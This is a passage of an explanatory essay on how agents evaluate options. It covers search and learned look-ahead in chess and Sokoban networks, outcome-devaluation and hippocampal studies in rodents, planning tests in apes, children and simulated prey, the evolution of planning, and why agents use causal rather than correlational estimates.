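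The network was strong even without search. An earlier AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion using search, scored only 3,144. But much of the network's strength came from earlier look-ahead, because it was trained partly to predict the moves that search selected.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared versions of two chess programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, in a tournament with 400 games per pair:

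| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

A policy network outputs a probability for each move. A value network rates positions, so a program that relies on it has to look one move ahead and rate the position each move would lead to. Both programs improved at each step.

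Braun's more recent experiment shows how the benefit changes with the amount of search. He trained a small chess network for two and a half days and tested it against Stockfish 13, a conventional chess engine, at fixed search limits:

| Searches per move | None | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 1,658 | 2,456 | 2,925 | 3,114 | 3,251 |

The first 100 searches added 798 points, while the increase from 10,000 to 100,000 added only 137. Each match had 100 games, which leaves an uncertainty of about 50 points either way, too little to change the overall pattern. The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to the network playing without search, because Braun designed it to work with search. A network designed to play as well as possible without search might have been larger and slower.

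### Looking ahead during training instead

Ruoss and colleagues built such a network. They used Stockfish 16, which does search, to score every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. During a game, the network scores each legal move and the program plays the highest-scoring one.

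The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In the tournament with other programs it scored 2,299, well below the 2,711 of the Stockfish version that supplied its training data. Memorization cannot explain its strength, because it solved 95.4 per cent of a set of puzzles, only 1.33 per cent of which had appeared in training. The designers had moved the look-ahead into training, as a designer does when she fills in a table, but the network also gave good answers in positions nobody had evaluated.

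This program closely resembles one of the intermediate cases in the debate about CSAs, a program that scores every legal move without working out the position it leads to. Its scores were trained to match the estimated chance of winning after each move, so it seems reasonable to count them as "would" calculations. A variant trained only to pick Stockfish's best move solved fewer puzzles (65.7 per cent against 83.3, in a test with smaller networks). But this is weak evidence that scoring options helps, because the variant had far fewer training examples, and a further test suggested that the smaller training set explained most of the difference.

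Without search, the program sometimes failed to finish off won games. In one position it could force checkmate in three moves or in five, and both options fell into its highest category of scores. It had no memory of which plan it had started, so it could switch between winning plans without completing one, and might eventually draw or lose. Ruoss and colleagues reduced the problem by having Stockfish choose when the best five moves all looked almost certain to win. (Better networks might need less help. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) points out that Ruoss and colleagues wanted to reproduce a search algorithm, not to build the strongest player they could.)

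In backgammon, better training can help more than looking slightly further ahead. *PureTD* (Strehl, 2026) describes a network that beats two open-source programs, GNU Backgammon and Open Sage, when they look one turn further ahead than it does. It also runs at least 3.5 times faster. The network has up to 563,000 parameters, compared with about 30,000 in each of GNU Backgammon's three networks.

Strehl describes this as play without search, but his program still rates the position that each candidate move would produce, so it makes "would" calculations too. Backgammon is also not deterministic, because it uses dice. For deterministic board games, he cites 2026 work by Boige and colleagues, who found that training without tree search could compete with AlphaZero's method. Strehl expects a better network to also make a better program when someone adds search to it, and these findings don't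 suggest that look-ahead stops being useful once a network is good enough.

### Look-ahead that nobody programmed

A network that plays without search might rely on rules of thumb, or it might have learned to look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this on Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network passes information about the 64 squares through 15 layers. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

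They tested this by transplanting part of the network's internal state:

1. Change one detail of the board so that the network prefers a different move, choosing a detail that barely affects the weaker network.
2. Run the network on the changed board and record its internal values for one square at one layer.
3. Run it on the original board, replace its values for that square with the recorded ones, and let the run continue.
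4. See how much the probability of the correct first move falls.

When they did this in the tenth layer to the square where the third move would land, the average effect was large enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The strongest effect from any of the ordinary squares would have lowered it only to about 37 per cent. They also severed a single link, out of about 1.5 million, that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this would have lowered a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. A simple classifier could also read the third move from the network's internal values with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained copy.

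This is good evidence that the network uses information about a future move, at least in difficult puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, as a CSA has to.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to finding it. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a deterministic puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had learned by trial and error, without being given a model for predicting the results of its moves. Bush and colleagues could read the agent's plan from its network by finding, for each square, whether the agent was going to step there or push a box from there, and in which direction.

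To test whether the plan affected the agent's behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then changed the agent's internal values to represent never taking the short route and making a first step along the long one. As a control, they made changes of similar size using random values. The table gives the range of success rates across the network's three layers.

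| Intended change | Plan values | Random values |
|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the longer route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Agent pushes a box along the longer route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

In some levels the map first showed a direct route that would not work, then changed to a longer one that would. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans became better predictions of its later actions. The agent seems to form a plan, evaluate it and replace it if necessary, although the evidence that it evaluates plans comes mainly from individual examples.

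A later study of a newer Leela network suggests that it works on several candidate moves at once. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the network's internal signals and recorded which moves became more or less likely. The signals supporting different moves followed largely separate paths. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues found that the network made this error because it gave too much weight to defensive considerations around one of the pawns. The separate paths fit a network that evaluates several options, but they could also carry several rules of thumb.

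### When a network finds the right move and rejects it

Learned look-ahead does not always determine what a network does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which stopping at an earlier layer would have given the right move but the final output was wrong.

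They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these failures and found the look-ahead largely intact. A classifier could still read the correct third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved. But 87.3 per cent of the failed puzzles required a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to favour safer moves. When they adjusted a late layer so that the opponent's threats counted for less, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had failed. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so the preference for safety was sometimes right.

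Explicitly comparing outcomes would have prevented most of these errors. The network also has an output that rates positions, and in 97 per cent of the failures it rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. Leela's ordinary tree search makes such comparisons, and with enough search it solved the puzzles too.

### Does training favour networks that search?

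Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues predicted in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that training would sometimes produce networks that search through possible outputs or plans for one that scores well by some internally represented goal. They expected this partly because a network that searches can find good actions in situations that training did not cover. They also argued that training often favours simple solutions, and a search procedure can be much simpler than a full list of the responses it produces. However, they gave reasons why training might not favour search, such as a penalty for slow computation.

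They illustrated the argument with a toy model, which resembles the case for letting an agent evaluate situations as they arise. Let P be the total effort available for training, N the number of different situations, and x the amount of search the network does in each one. Let f(x) be the training effort needed to make it search that much. The best amount of search is the x that maximizes

(P − f(x))/N + x.

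Training has to divide its remaining effort among all N situations, whereas the network can search afresh in each one. Suppose, for illustration, that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, for a total of 1,002.5, which is hardly better than the 1,000 without search. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, for a total of 125 instead of 100. Search therefore becomes more worthwhile as situations become more varied.

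The findings in chess and Sokoban support the prediction that look-ahead can arise without anyone programming it. The Sokoban evidence is stronger because that agent was not trained on the results of tree search, whereas Leela's network was and may have learned look-ahead by imitating them. The Sokoban agent's design did help, since its network repeats its calculations several times before each move, but Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a more ordinary network.

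The evidence gives less support to the idea that a system must either search or store responses. Ruoss and colleagues' network handles new positions well, but nobody has shown whether it searches internally or uses rules of thumb that generalize. Leela's network contains both look-ahead and preferences that can override it. These studies also don't test the toy model's main claim. Testing it would require training similar networks on more and less varied tasks and measuring how much each one searches. Chess and Sokoban may also reward look-ahead more than most tasks do.

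### When the opponent knows the program

None of these programs is part of the game it plays. Retreating a knight leads to the same position whether the program searched a million positions or picked the move at random, so the search can safely ignore the program's own code. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box depend on how the agent chooses. A chess program could not learn by searching more deeply whether to treat those contents as fixed, so its success at chess is no evidence that it would handle such a problem well.

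Even in chess, an opponent can learn to predict a program. A person who beats a deterministic program could beat it again by repeating the same moves. Partly for this reason, Ruoss and colleagues added a little randomness to their program's first five moves on Lichess. They could not rule out that frequent opponents would find other weaknesses. The program's scores are based on the board and don't account for what an opponent has learned about it, so its designers had to address that risk themselves.

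## How could natural selection have produced animals that evaluate options?

Nobody designed animals, so if some of them evaluate their options, natural selection must have favoured that ability or something that led to it. Salamon assumes that a fair number of animals have the ability, but it is hard to tell by watching them. A rat that runs straight to some food may have compared the places it could go, or it may be repeating a movement that worked before. Psychologists have designed experiments in which these two kinds of rat would behave differently.

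### Making the reward worthless

Overwriting one number in the fruit program's memory changes what the program does. In the 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did something similar to rats, using a test called outcome devaluation. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes the most common method, which makes the food worthless by pairing it with illness. A typical experiment has three stages:

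1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats some pellets and the experimenter injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. The rat stops liking the pellets.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenter counts how often it presses.

Psychologists call the rat's pressing a habit if it presses as often as rats that still like the pellets, and goal-directed if it presses less. The lever delivers nothing in the last stage so that the rat can't learn by pressing it that the result is now bad. To press less, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing brings pellets, and that pellets are bad.

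A rat that stored only how well pressing had paid could not do this. Suppose it stores a value V for pressing and moves V a tenth of the way towards the payoff after each press:

new V = V + 0.1 × (payoff − V).

If a pellet used to be worth 10, V starts at 10. Making the pellets worthless doesn't change V until the rat presses again. V falls to 9 after that press and to 8.1 after the next, and it takes 22 presses to drop below 1. A rat that works out "pressing brings a pellet, and a pellet is worth 0" arrives at 0 before its first press.

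Real rats can behave either way. Adams found that rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after the reward was devalued, while rats that had made 500 kept pressing. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* also describes goal-directed actions becoming habits with practice.

An ill rat might press less simply because it is less active. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a version of the test that avoids this problem. Each mouse took the test twice, once after 45 minutes of access to the flavour of liquid food it had earned by pressing, and once after the same time with a different flavour. Mice with little training pressed less after access to the flavour they had earned, although they had consumed similar amounts both times.

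Dickinson and his colleagues tested whether the animal comes to dislike the lever itself because it associates the lever with the food. They trained rats to push a single pole one way for one food and the other way for another. When one food was made worthless, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it, which dislike of the pole cannot explain. These results are good evidence that some rats estimate what an action would bring and that the estimate affects what they do. The results don't show how many actions a rat considers before it chooses.

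### Looking down both arms of a maze

Recordings of rats' brain activity seemed to show the rats considering one option after another. The hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, contains "place cells", each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular place. Researchers can estimate the rat's position by recording many of these cells.

In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that the position represented in a rat's hippocampus sometimes differs from the rat's actual position. According to *The hippocampus and exploration*, cells that represent other places fired in a coordinated way while rats were at a difficult choice point. *Learning and executing goal-directed choices by internally generated sequences* describes a T-shaped maze in which a high or low tone indicated which arm held the reward. As the rat approached the junction, the position represented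 in its hippocampus moved ahead of it.

Kenneth Kay and colleagues found a more regular pattern in 2020. As a rat approached a fork, its place cells could represent the left arm, then the right arm, then the left again. In *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, Comrie, Frank and Kay (2022) point out that each representation can last only about 125 milliseconds, one cycle of a brain rhythm called theta, and that the alternation can continue for many cycles. They suggest that the hippocampus represents possibilities in general, as well as the past and the expected future. The alternation looks a lot like the loop in the fruit program, with one option per cycle.

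But the same alternation occurs when there is no fork. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) recorded 16 rats searching an open box for scattered food. They looked mainly at the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. The position represented there swept outwards at about 24° to one side of the rat's head, then to the other side in the next cycle. Sweeps alternated strictly in 80 per cent of groups of three, compared with 61 per cent when the researchers shuffled their directions. Some sweeps went through walls or off the edges of raised tracks, to places the rat had never been and could not reach. Sweeps also continued during REM sleep.

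Vollan and colleagues then simulated an agent that pointed each sweep where it would overlap least with earlier ones. This agent also settled into alternating left and right. The rats may therefore be scanning their surroundings efficiently, whether or not they have a decision to make.

Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, show how such a scan could look like a comparison of two arms of a maze. They simulated a rat whose entorhinal signal swept 20° left and right in turn, regardless of the maze's shape. The usual decoding method can only return positions on the track, so it decoded a sweep into the empty space on the left as a sweep down the left arm.

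They also analysed recordings from one of Vollan's rats in an M-shaped maze. Its hippocampal activity alternated at the fork, but also on return trips, when the task always required the same turn, and at most of the corners where the rat could go only one way. The matching entorhinal activity came roughly 30 to 40 milliseconds earlier. This is strong evidence, though from a single animal, that alternation alone does not indicate a choice. Nakano and colleagues cite other experiments in which sweeps leaned towards goals or represented distant places according to the rules of the task, which a fixed scan would not explain.

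They propose testing rats in an F-shaped maze, where both arms leave the stem on the same side. If the activity still alternated between the two arms, a fixed left–right scan could not fully explain it.

The sweeps Kay's group recorded did not predict which arm the rat would take, but they could still be evaluations, because an agent that considers both arms equally before choosing would produce the same result. A better test is whether interfering with the sweeps changes the choice. Nakano and colleagues describe two studies in which researchers disrupted the region that helps generate the theta rhythm. Disruption as the animal approached the choice point did not impair its performance, but disruption at other stages of the task did. The case for evaluation is therefore weaker here than in the Sokoban agent, where changing the plan changed the route.

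Activity at other times may be more closely connected with choice. In *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task*, researchers could predict a mouse's route from its hippocampal activity while it waited to set off, from the third session onwards. But the activity might represent a choice the mouse had already made. Cells in the prefrontal cortex, which is also involved in planning, can fire on alternate theta cycles too. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that 50 per cent of rhythmic cells did so on outbound runs and 53 per cent on inbound runs. These similar figures are at least as consistent with a general rhythm as with a process that starts when the animal faces a hard choice.

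### One treat, two exits

In 2016, Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf dropped a treat into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. The treat could come out of either exit, so the only way to be sure of catching it was to put a hand under each.

The test requires no language, and *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare* explains how the test's design rules out some other reasons for failing. The treat falls in front of the participants, so they don't need to imagine another place. It is equally likely to come out of either exit, and covering the second takes almost no effort, so participants have no good reason to ignore one. But a child who fails might still have a more general difficulty preparing for several events at once.

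Four-year-olds usually cover both exits on the first trial and keep doing so. Two-year-olds rarely do on the first trial, though some learn to. Asian elephants tested on their own performed about as well as two-year-olds, according to *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*. Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) summarize their own results with 14 apes and monkeys in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*. Three chimpanzees, an orangutan and a capuchin monkey covered both exits without training, but all five later went back to covering one. Since one hand catches the treat about half the time, an animal that learns only from rewards has some reason to settle for covering one exit.

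Physical difficulty cannot be the whole reason apes rarely cover both exits when they can't predict where a treat will fall. In an independent experiment, chimpanzees covered two tubes on 24.4 per cent of trials when a treat fell down each, but on only 3.4 per cent when one treat fell down an unpredictable tube.

In 2023, Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested chimpanzees with an easier action. Two platforms held food, and a falling stone would tip the food off a platform unless the chimpanzee held it steady. The chimpanzees first practised holding both platforms. When the stone fell through a forked tube and could hit either platform, they held both on 72 per cent of trials. When it fell through a straight tube and could hit only one, they still held both on 49 per cent.

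Redshaw and Suddendorf think these chimpanzees may simply have wanted both pieces of food, and that a tube exit above each platform drew their attention to both. Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, accept that the second exit could have had this effect. But they point to an earlier experiment in which chimpanzees stopped searching after finding a reward in the first box, which suggests they were not just trying to get every reward. Chimpanzees did badly, however, on another test, in which one container was certain to hold a reward and another only might.

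Both sides agree that the results are mixed, and Engelmann and colleagues propose that researchers with opposing views design the next tests together. They also distinguish between thinking about what one might do and preparing for events one does not control. Children can do the first before they can do the second. Three-year-olds who fail the forked-tube test can choose between a container that is certain to give them what they want and one that only might.

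An ape could therefore fail the forked-tube test and still be a CSA. It might compare "cover the left exit" with "cover the right exit", find them equally good, and pick one without considering "cover both". The test measures whether an animal can represent two incompatible events and think of an action that prepares for both, which is more than Salamon's definition requires.

### Do people choose the way they say they do?

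Humans seem the clearest case of animals that evaluate options, but the evidence is often their own account of how they chose, and Salamon's critics suspected that people often make up such accounts afterwards. (Some fast reactions, one critic added, leave the brain no time to construct several responses and evaluate them all.)

An experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson supports this objection. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They said they had chosen on quality, and hardly anyone accepted that position could have affected their choice.

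In 2011 the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and several colleagues published a test that does not depend on what people say. A participant chooses one of two symbols. The left symbol leads to a blue screen 70 per cent of the time and to a green screen otherwise, and the right symbol does the reverse. (The colours are for illustration.) Each screen offers another choice that may pay money, and the odds of payment change slowly.

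Suppose someone picks the left symbol, happens to reach the green screen, and wins. What should they pick next?

| Way of choosing | Next choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat what paid | Left | The left symbol led to a win |
| Work out where each symbol leads | Right | The right symbol usually leads to the green screen |

Participants' choices showed a mixture of the two patterns. Thomas Akam and colleagues later showed that some sophisticated habits can also produce the planner's pattern, so the test is not conclusive. It does show that rationalizing after the event cannot fully explain the results, because a story invented after a choice could not have produced the pattern of choices. The objection means we should count fewer human choices as evaluations, but still some.

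### When does a flexible response pay?

Selection favours evaluating options only if doing so changes an animal's behaviour in ways that help it leave more offspring. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith analysed a simpler case, in which an animal can either always do the same thing or adjust its behaviour to its surroundings.

Suppose a fish's food is usually near the surface but sometimes on the bottom. A fixed fish always feeds at the surface. A flexible fish dives when the water looks cloudy, because food tends to sink then. Let P be the chance that the food is near the surface, g₁ the gain from being near the surface when the food is there, and g₂ the gain from being on the bottom when the food is there.

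- When the food is on the bottom, the flexible fish correctly dives with probability h. Compared with the fixed fish, it gains (1 − P) × h × g₂ on average.
- When the food is at the surface, it dives by mistake with probability e. This loses it P × e × g₁ on average.
- It pays a cost k on every day, for the eyes and nerves it needs to respond.

Flexibility is therefore better when

(1 − P)·h·g₂ − P·e·g₁ − k > 0.

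If P is 0.7, h is 0.9, e is 0.1, both gains are 10 and k is 1, the result is 2.7 − 0.7 − 1 = 1, so selection favours the flexible fish. The advantage shrinks as the surroundings become more stable. It disappears when P reaches 0.8, and at 0.9 the flexible fish is worse off by 1. A poor cue can also remove the advantage. If P is 0.7 but h is 0.7 and e is 0.3, the gains and losses from diving cancel out, and subtracting k leaves the flexible fish worse off by 1.

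This explains why animals respond to their surroundings, but the flexible fish makes no "would" calculation. It follows the rule "if the water is cloudy, dive". Before subtracting the resources each method uses, a fish that estimated the food at each depth would gain 3 even if it never made a mistake, compared with 2 for the fish that follows the cue. Evaluation would be worth having only if it used less than 1 more than the rule. To explain why selection produced evaluators, we need problems that animals solve badly by following simple cues.

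### What evaluation could add

The philosopher David Papineau emphasizes that means-end reasoning lets an animal combine separate pieces of general information. Suppose a monkey has learned that shaking a branch brings down fruit, and has separately learned that fallen fruit attracts wild pigs. If it can combine these facts, it can avoid shaking the branch while its infant is on the ground. A monkey that only repeats actions that have been rewarded would first have to shake a branch and see the pigs arrive, perhaps more than once. The rats in the devaluation test do a simpler version of this reasoning when they combine what they know about the lever with what they know about the pellets.

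Learning by trial and error can also be fatal. Daniel Dennett uses a series of imaginary creatures to show how evolution might have addressed this. "Darwinian" creatures have fixed behaviour, and selection removes those with bad behaviour. "Skinnerian" creatures try various actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards, if the first attempt does not kill them. "Popperian" creatures first test actions in an internal model of the world, so a bad idea can fail there without harming the creature. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said this lets our hypotheses die in our stead.

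Suppose an animal meets ten unfamiliar situations in its life, and each time the action it is inclined to try has a 5 per cent chance of killing it. Its chance of surviving all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If an internal model let it reject four fifths of the fatal actions, that chance would rise to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. The benefit depends on the model correctly predicting the results of actions the animal has never tried. A general fear of unfamiliar things might save almost as many lives with fewer resources, but a fearful animal would also miss opportunities.

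In 2005, Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan gave a more exact account of when planning should work better than stored values. Planning can use new information immediately, but searching through many steps takes effort and introduces errors. Stored values are quick to use, but they become accurate only after a lot of experience and are slow to change. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain has both systems and relies on whichever is less uncertain in a given situation.

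This predicts that animals will plan when a task is new or the reward is only a step or two away, and rely on habit when a task is long and familiar. It explains why Adams's rats stopped responding to devaluation after more training. It also gives animals something close to a designer's "evaluate once, then store" method.

### Prey in open and cluttered places

In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated an environment that changes too quickly for this kind of storage to work well. A prey animal had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety while avoiding a predator. The predator moved about one and a half times as fast as the prey, chasing it three quarters of the time and moving at random otherwise.

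The prey chose its moves in one of two ways. A planning prey simulated its own possible moves and the predator's responses, using a form of the Monte Carlo tree search that game programs use, and planned again after every move. It could consider up to 5,000 future states, enough to look about six moves ahead. A habitual prey picked a complete route from a collection of routes that had led planners to safety, favouring the more successful ones, and followed it to the end whatever the predator did.

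Mugan and MacIver varied how many squares contained obstacles. They measured clutter by entropy, which for these grids gives the approximate percentages in the table.

| Terrain | Squares blocked | Which prey survived more often? |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0–5% | No significant difference |
| Patchy | 8–15% | Planning prey |
| Dense | 19–32% | No significant difference |

In open terrain, nearly all the best routes followed the edges, so prey that acted from habit could do well by repeating them. Dense terrain had few routes. Patchy terrain had many, and the best one depended on where the predator was. The planning prey used obstacles to hide and to lure the predator the wrong way.

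Planning also required good eyesight. When Mugan and MacIver restricted the prey's vision in patchy terrain to between one and five squares, planning did no better than habit had done with unrestricted vision. They relate this to the move of vertebrates onto land around 380 million years ago, which let the animals see about a hundred times farther. Fish in murky water often have about a second to react, which leaves little time to plan. Mugan and MacIver also compared their grids with measurements of natural habitats, and found that planning had a clear advantage in terrain like a savanna but no significant one in water, including coral reefs.

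The simulation may overstate how useful planning was in nature. The planning prey had a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator moved, and its calculations carried no penalty. More seriously, the prey it was compared with could not change course even when it saw the predator coming. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, this is close to comparing a flexible animal with a fixed one. A prey that followed the rule "if you see the predator, put the nearest obstacle between you and it" would also have been flexible, and might have survived nearly as often without imagining anything. Mugan and MacIver did not include such a prey, so their results show that responding to the predator is valuable in patchy terrain, but not how much of that value requires planning.

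Another of their results suggests that animals could avoid much of the effort of planning. They built a prey that followed habits in poorly connected areas and planned only when it entered or crossed areas with many connections. It survived about as often as one that planned all the time. Rats do something similar when they pause and look around at some junctions but run through the rest of a maze.

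Researchers have since built a real version of the chase. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) describes an arena of 331 hexagonal cells, in which thirsty mice try to reach water while a robot chases them and blasts them with air. The researchers placed the obstacles with Mugan and MacIver's findings in mind. An earlier study with a robot predator, *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (2022), used white noise to cover the robot's sound, so the mice had to rely mainly on sight. Its planning algorithms could match the mice in the time a mouse would have to decide. This makes it plausible that mice plan their escapes, but a program with good reactive rules might match them too.

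Mugan and MacIver think planning probably began in calmer conditions than a chase. For instance, an early mammal that found its way by smell might enter a new territory containing an insect nest and a predator's den. It could plan a safe route to the nest and repeat it until it became a habit. Later, in animals that could see further, selection might have favoured planning around things that move.

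### One origin or several?

Another participant in the 2009 discussion asked whether all the animals that evaluate options inherited the ability from a common ancestor. If so, thousands of species could have the ability because it evolved once, which would be much weaker evidence that it is useful than thousands of independent origins. The participant added that programs that evaluate options don't count as independent examples, because the people who wrote them may have copied their own way of thinking.

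The evidence suggests, though not conclusively, that planning evolved more than once. Mugan and MacIver describe planning in mammals and birds, which use corresponding brain regions for it even though their brains are structured differently. Reptiles have mental maps but show less evidence of planning, so birds and mammals may have evolved the ability separately. Among invertebrates, jumping spiders and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) show the best evidence of planning. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. If all these animals do compare options, they probably didn't inherit the ability from that ancestor. Jumping spiders and cephalopods also have unusually good eyesight for invertebrates, which fits the idea that planning is most useful to animals that can see far ahead.

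Even if planning evolved only once, its persistence would be some evidence that it is useful, because lineages can lose abilities whose benefits no longer justify the resources they use. Fish have a large nerve cell, the Mauthner cell, that triggers a very fast escape. Mugan and MacIver note that this circuit disappears in vertebrates after the amphibians, possibly because quick reactions at short range mattered less on land. Planning also uses a lot of resources, so if many lineages have kept it for millions of years, it has probably continued to benefit them, unless it depends on brain structures that they need for other reasons.

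The point about programs applies to chess engines, whose designers programmed them to search. It applies less to the Sokoban agent, which learned to form plans although nobody programmed it to. People chose its puzzles and network structure, so it is only partly independent of human design. Still, it shows that trial and error can produce something like evaluation without copying it from a human.

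An ability may also have become common for a reason other than its current use. Mugan and MacIver suggest that brain circuits evolved to plan movements through space, and that animals later used them for other tasks, such as making tools or dealing with group members. If so, people may be able to compare job offers partly because their distant ancestors had to plan routes past predators.

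## Why are the "would"s in common use causal ones?

An animal that plans a route past a predator estimates what its movements would cause. It doesn't treat the route it picks as evidence of where the predator already is. People reason in much the same way when they compare job offers. But agents can interpret "would" in other ways, and with some of these they would earn more in Newcomb's problem, so we need to explain why causal estimates are common.

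### Effective strategies

In 1979 the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that agents need causal information to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. Two things can reliably occur together even though producing one does nothing to bring about the other. Eagle (2023), in *Causal Fictionalism*, illustrates this with the mock airstrips of the "cargo cults" of Melanesia. During the Second World War, clothing and medicine arrived where there were airstrips, but building mock airstrips brought no deliveries. (Eagle notes that the real history is more complex.)

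Suppose an army sets up bases on 20 of 100 islands. Every base has an airstrip and receives cargo, while the other 80 islands have neither. The people on one of those 80 islands are wondering whether to build an airstrip, which would take 30 days' work. A delivery of cargo would be worth 100 days' work to them.

| Basis of the estimate | Build | Don't build |
|---|---|---|
| How often islands with and without airstrips get cargo | 100 − 30 = 70 | 0 |
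| What building an airstrip would cause | 0 − 30 = −30 | 0 |

The first row uses the correlation, which is perfect. The second uses Pearl's method. The islanders set "airstrip" to "yes" by hand, which doesn't give them a base, and the army delivers cargo only to its bases. An agent that acted on the correlation would waste 30 days.

Looking only at islands without a base would not help the islanders avoid the mistake. None of those islands has an airstrip, so the records don't show what happens when an island has an airstrip but no base, which is the case they are considering. They need either some knowledge of why cargo arrives or an experiment, such as building one simple airstrip and waiting.

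Eagle contrasts the airstrips with nets that protect children from malaria. The nets are also correlated with the desired result, but they have a plausible mechanism for producing it. A tinfoil hat is ineffective for the simpler reason that the chance of someone reading your mind is the same with or without it.

The fundamental laws of physics don't identify particular things, such as the nets, as causes. In relativity, what happens at one place and time depends on a complete cross-section of its past, and a small part of that cross-section isn't enough to determine it. As Eagle points out, we can predict that a net will stop a mosquito only if we assume that nothing from outside damages it. People ignore such interference because it is unlikely, but the laws alone don't justify ignoring it.

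Causal "would"s are therefore selective, which suits agents that can control only a few things near them, such as an islander who can hang a net but can't set the state of the universe.

### Do rats distinguish seeing from doing?

An agent with causal "would"s should draw different conclusions from an event it observes and the same event when it has produced it. In 2006 Aaron Blaisdell and his colleagues tested whether rats do this. Their experiment, which they reported in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, had roughly these stages:

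1. On some occasions a light comes on and a tone follows. On others the light comes on and food follows.
2. Later, some rats hear the tone without having done anything to produce it. Others have a lever that sounds the tone when they press it.
3. The experimenters count how often the rats put their noses into the food tray.

Hearing the tone gives a rat some reason to think that the light came on, and therefore that food is coming, unless the rat produced the tone by pressing the lever. In that case, the press explains the tone. As expected, the rats that had produced the tone checked the tray less. Rats that had produced a different sound, which had come directly before food in training, checked the tray about as much as rats that heard it without producing it.

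Dominic Dwyer, Julia Starns and Robert Honey challenged this interpretation in 2009, arguing that pressing a lever competes with visiting the food tray, so a rat that has just pressed may check the tray less whatever it believes about the tone. If competition were the whole explanation, we would also expect pressing to reduce visits after the sound that directly signalled food. Blaisdell's group found no such reduction, but a strong expectation of food might overcome the competition more easily than a weak one. The experiment is therefore suggestive but not strong evidence.

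Even if the rats reasoned causally, they were not choosing between options, so the devaluation tests are better evidence that rats use estimates to choose.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Two theorems suggest that agents need causal knowledge if they are to cope with enough variety. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider agents that must keep performing well when their environment changes. A doctor, for instance, might move to a ward where all the patients take a drug that affects several diseases. She knows about the drug but can't experiment on the patients to find out how her decisions should change. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

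- The agent's decision affects its payoff but not the facts that the decision is about. A diagnosis does not change which disease the patient has.
- The best decision depends on how likely the various facts are.
- Someone can change any variable in the environment, or choose at random between such changes, and tell the agent what they have done. The agent's expected payoff must then be within δ of the best possible.

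Under these assumptions, the agent's decisions almost always determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its payoff. The model is exact if δ is 0. For small δ, its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may leave out weak causal links.

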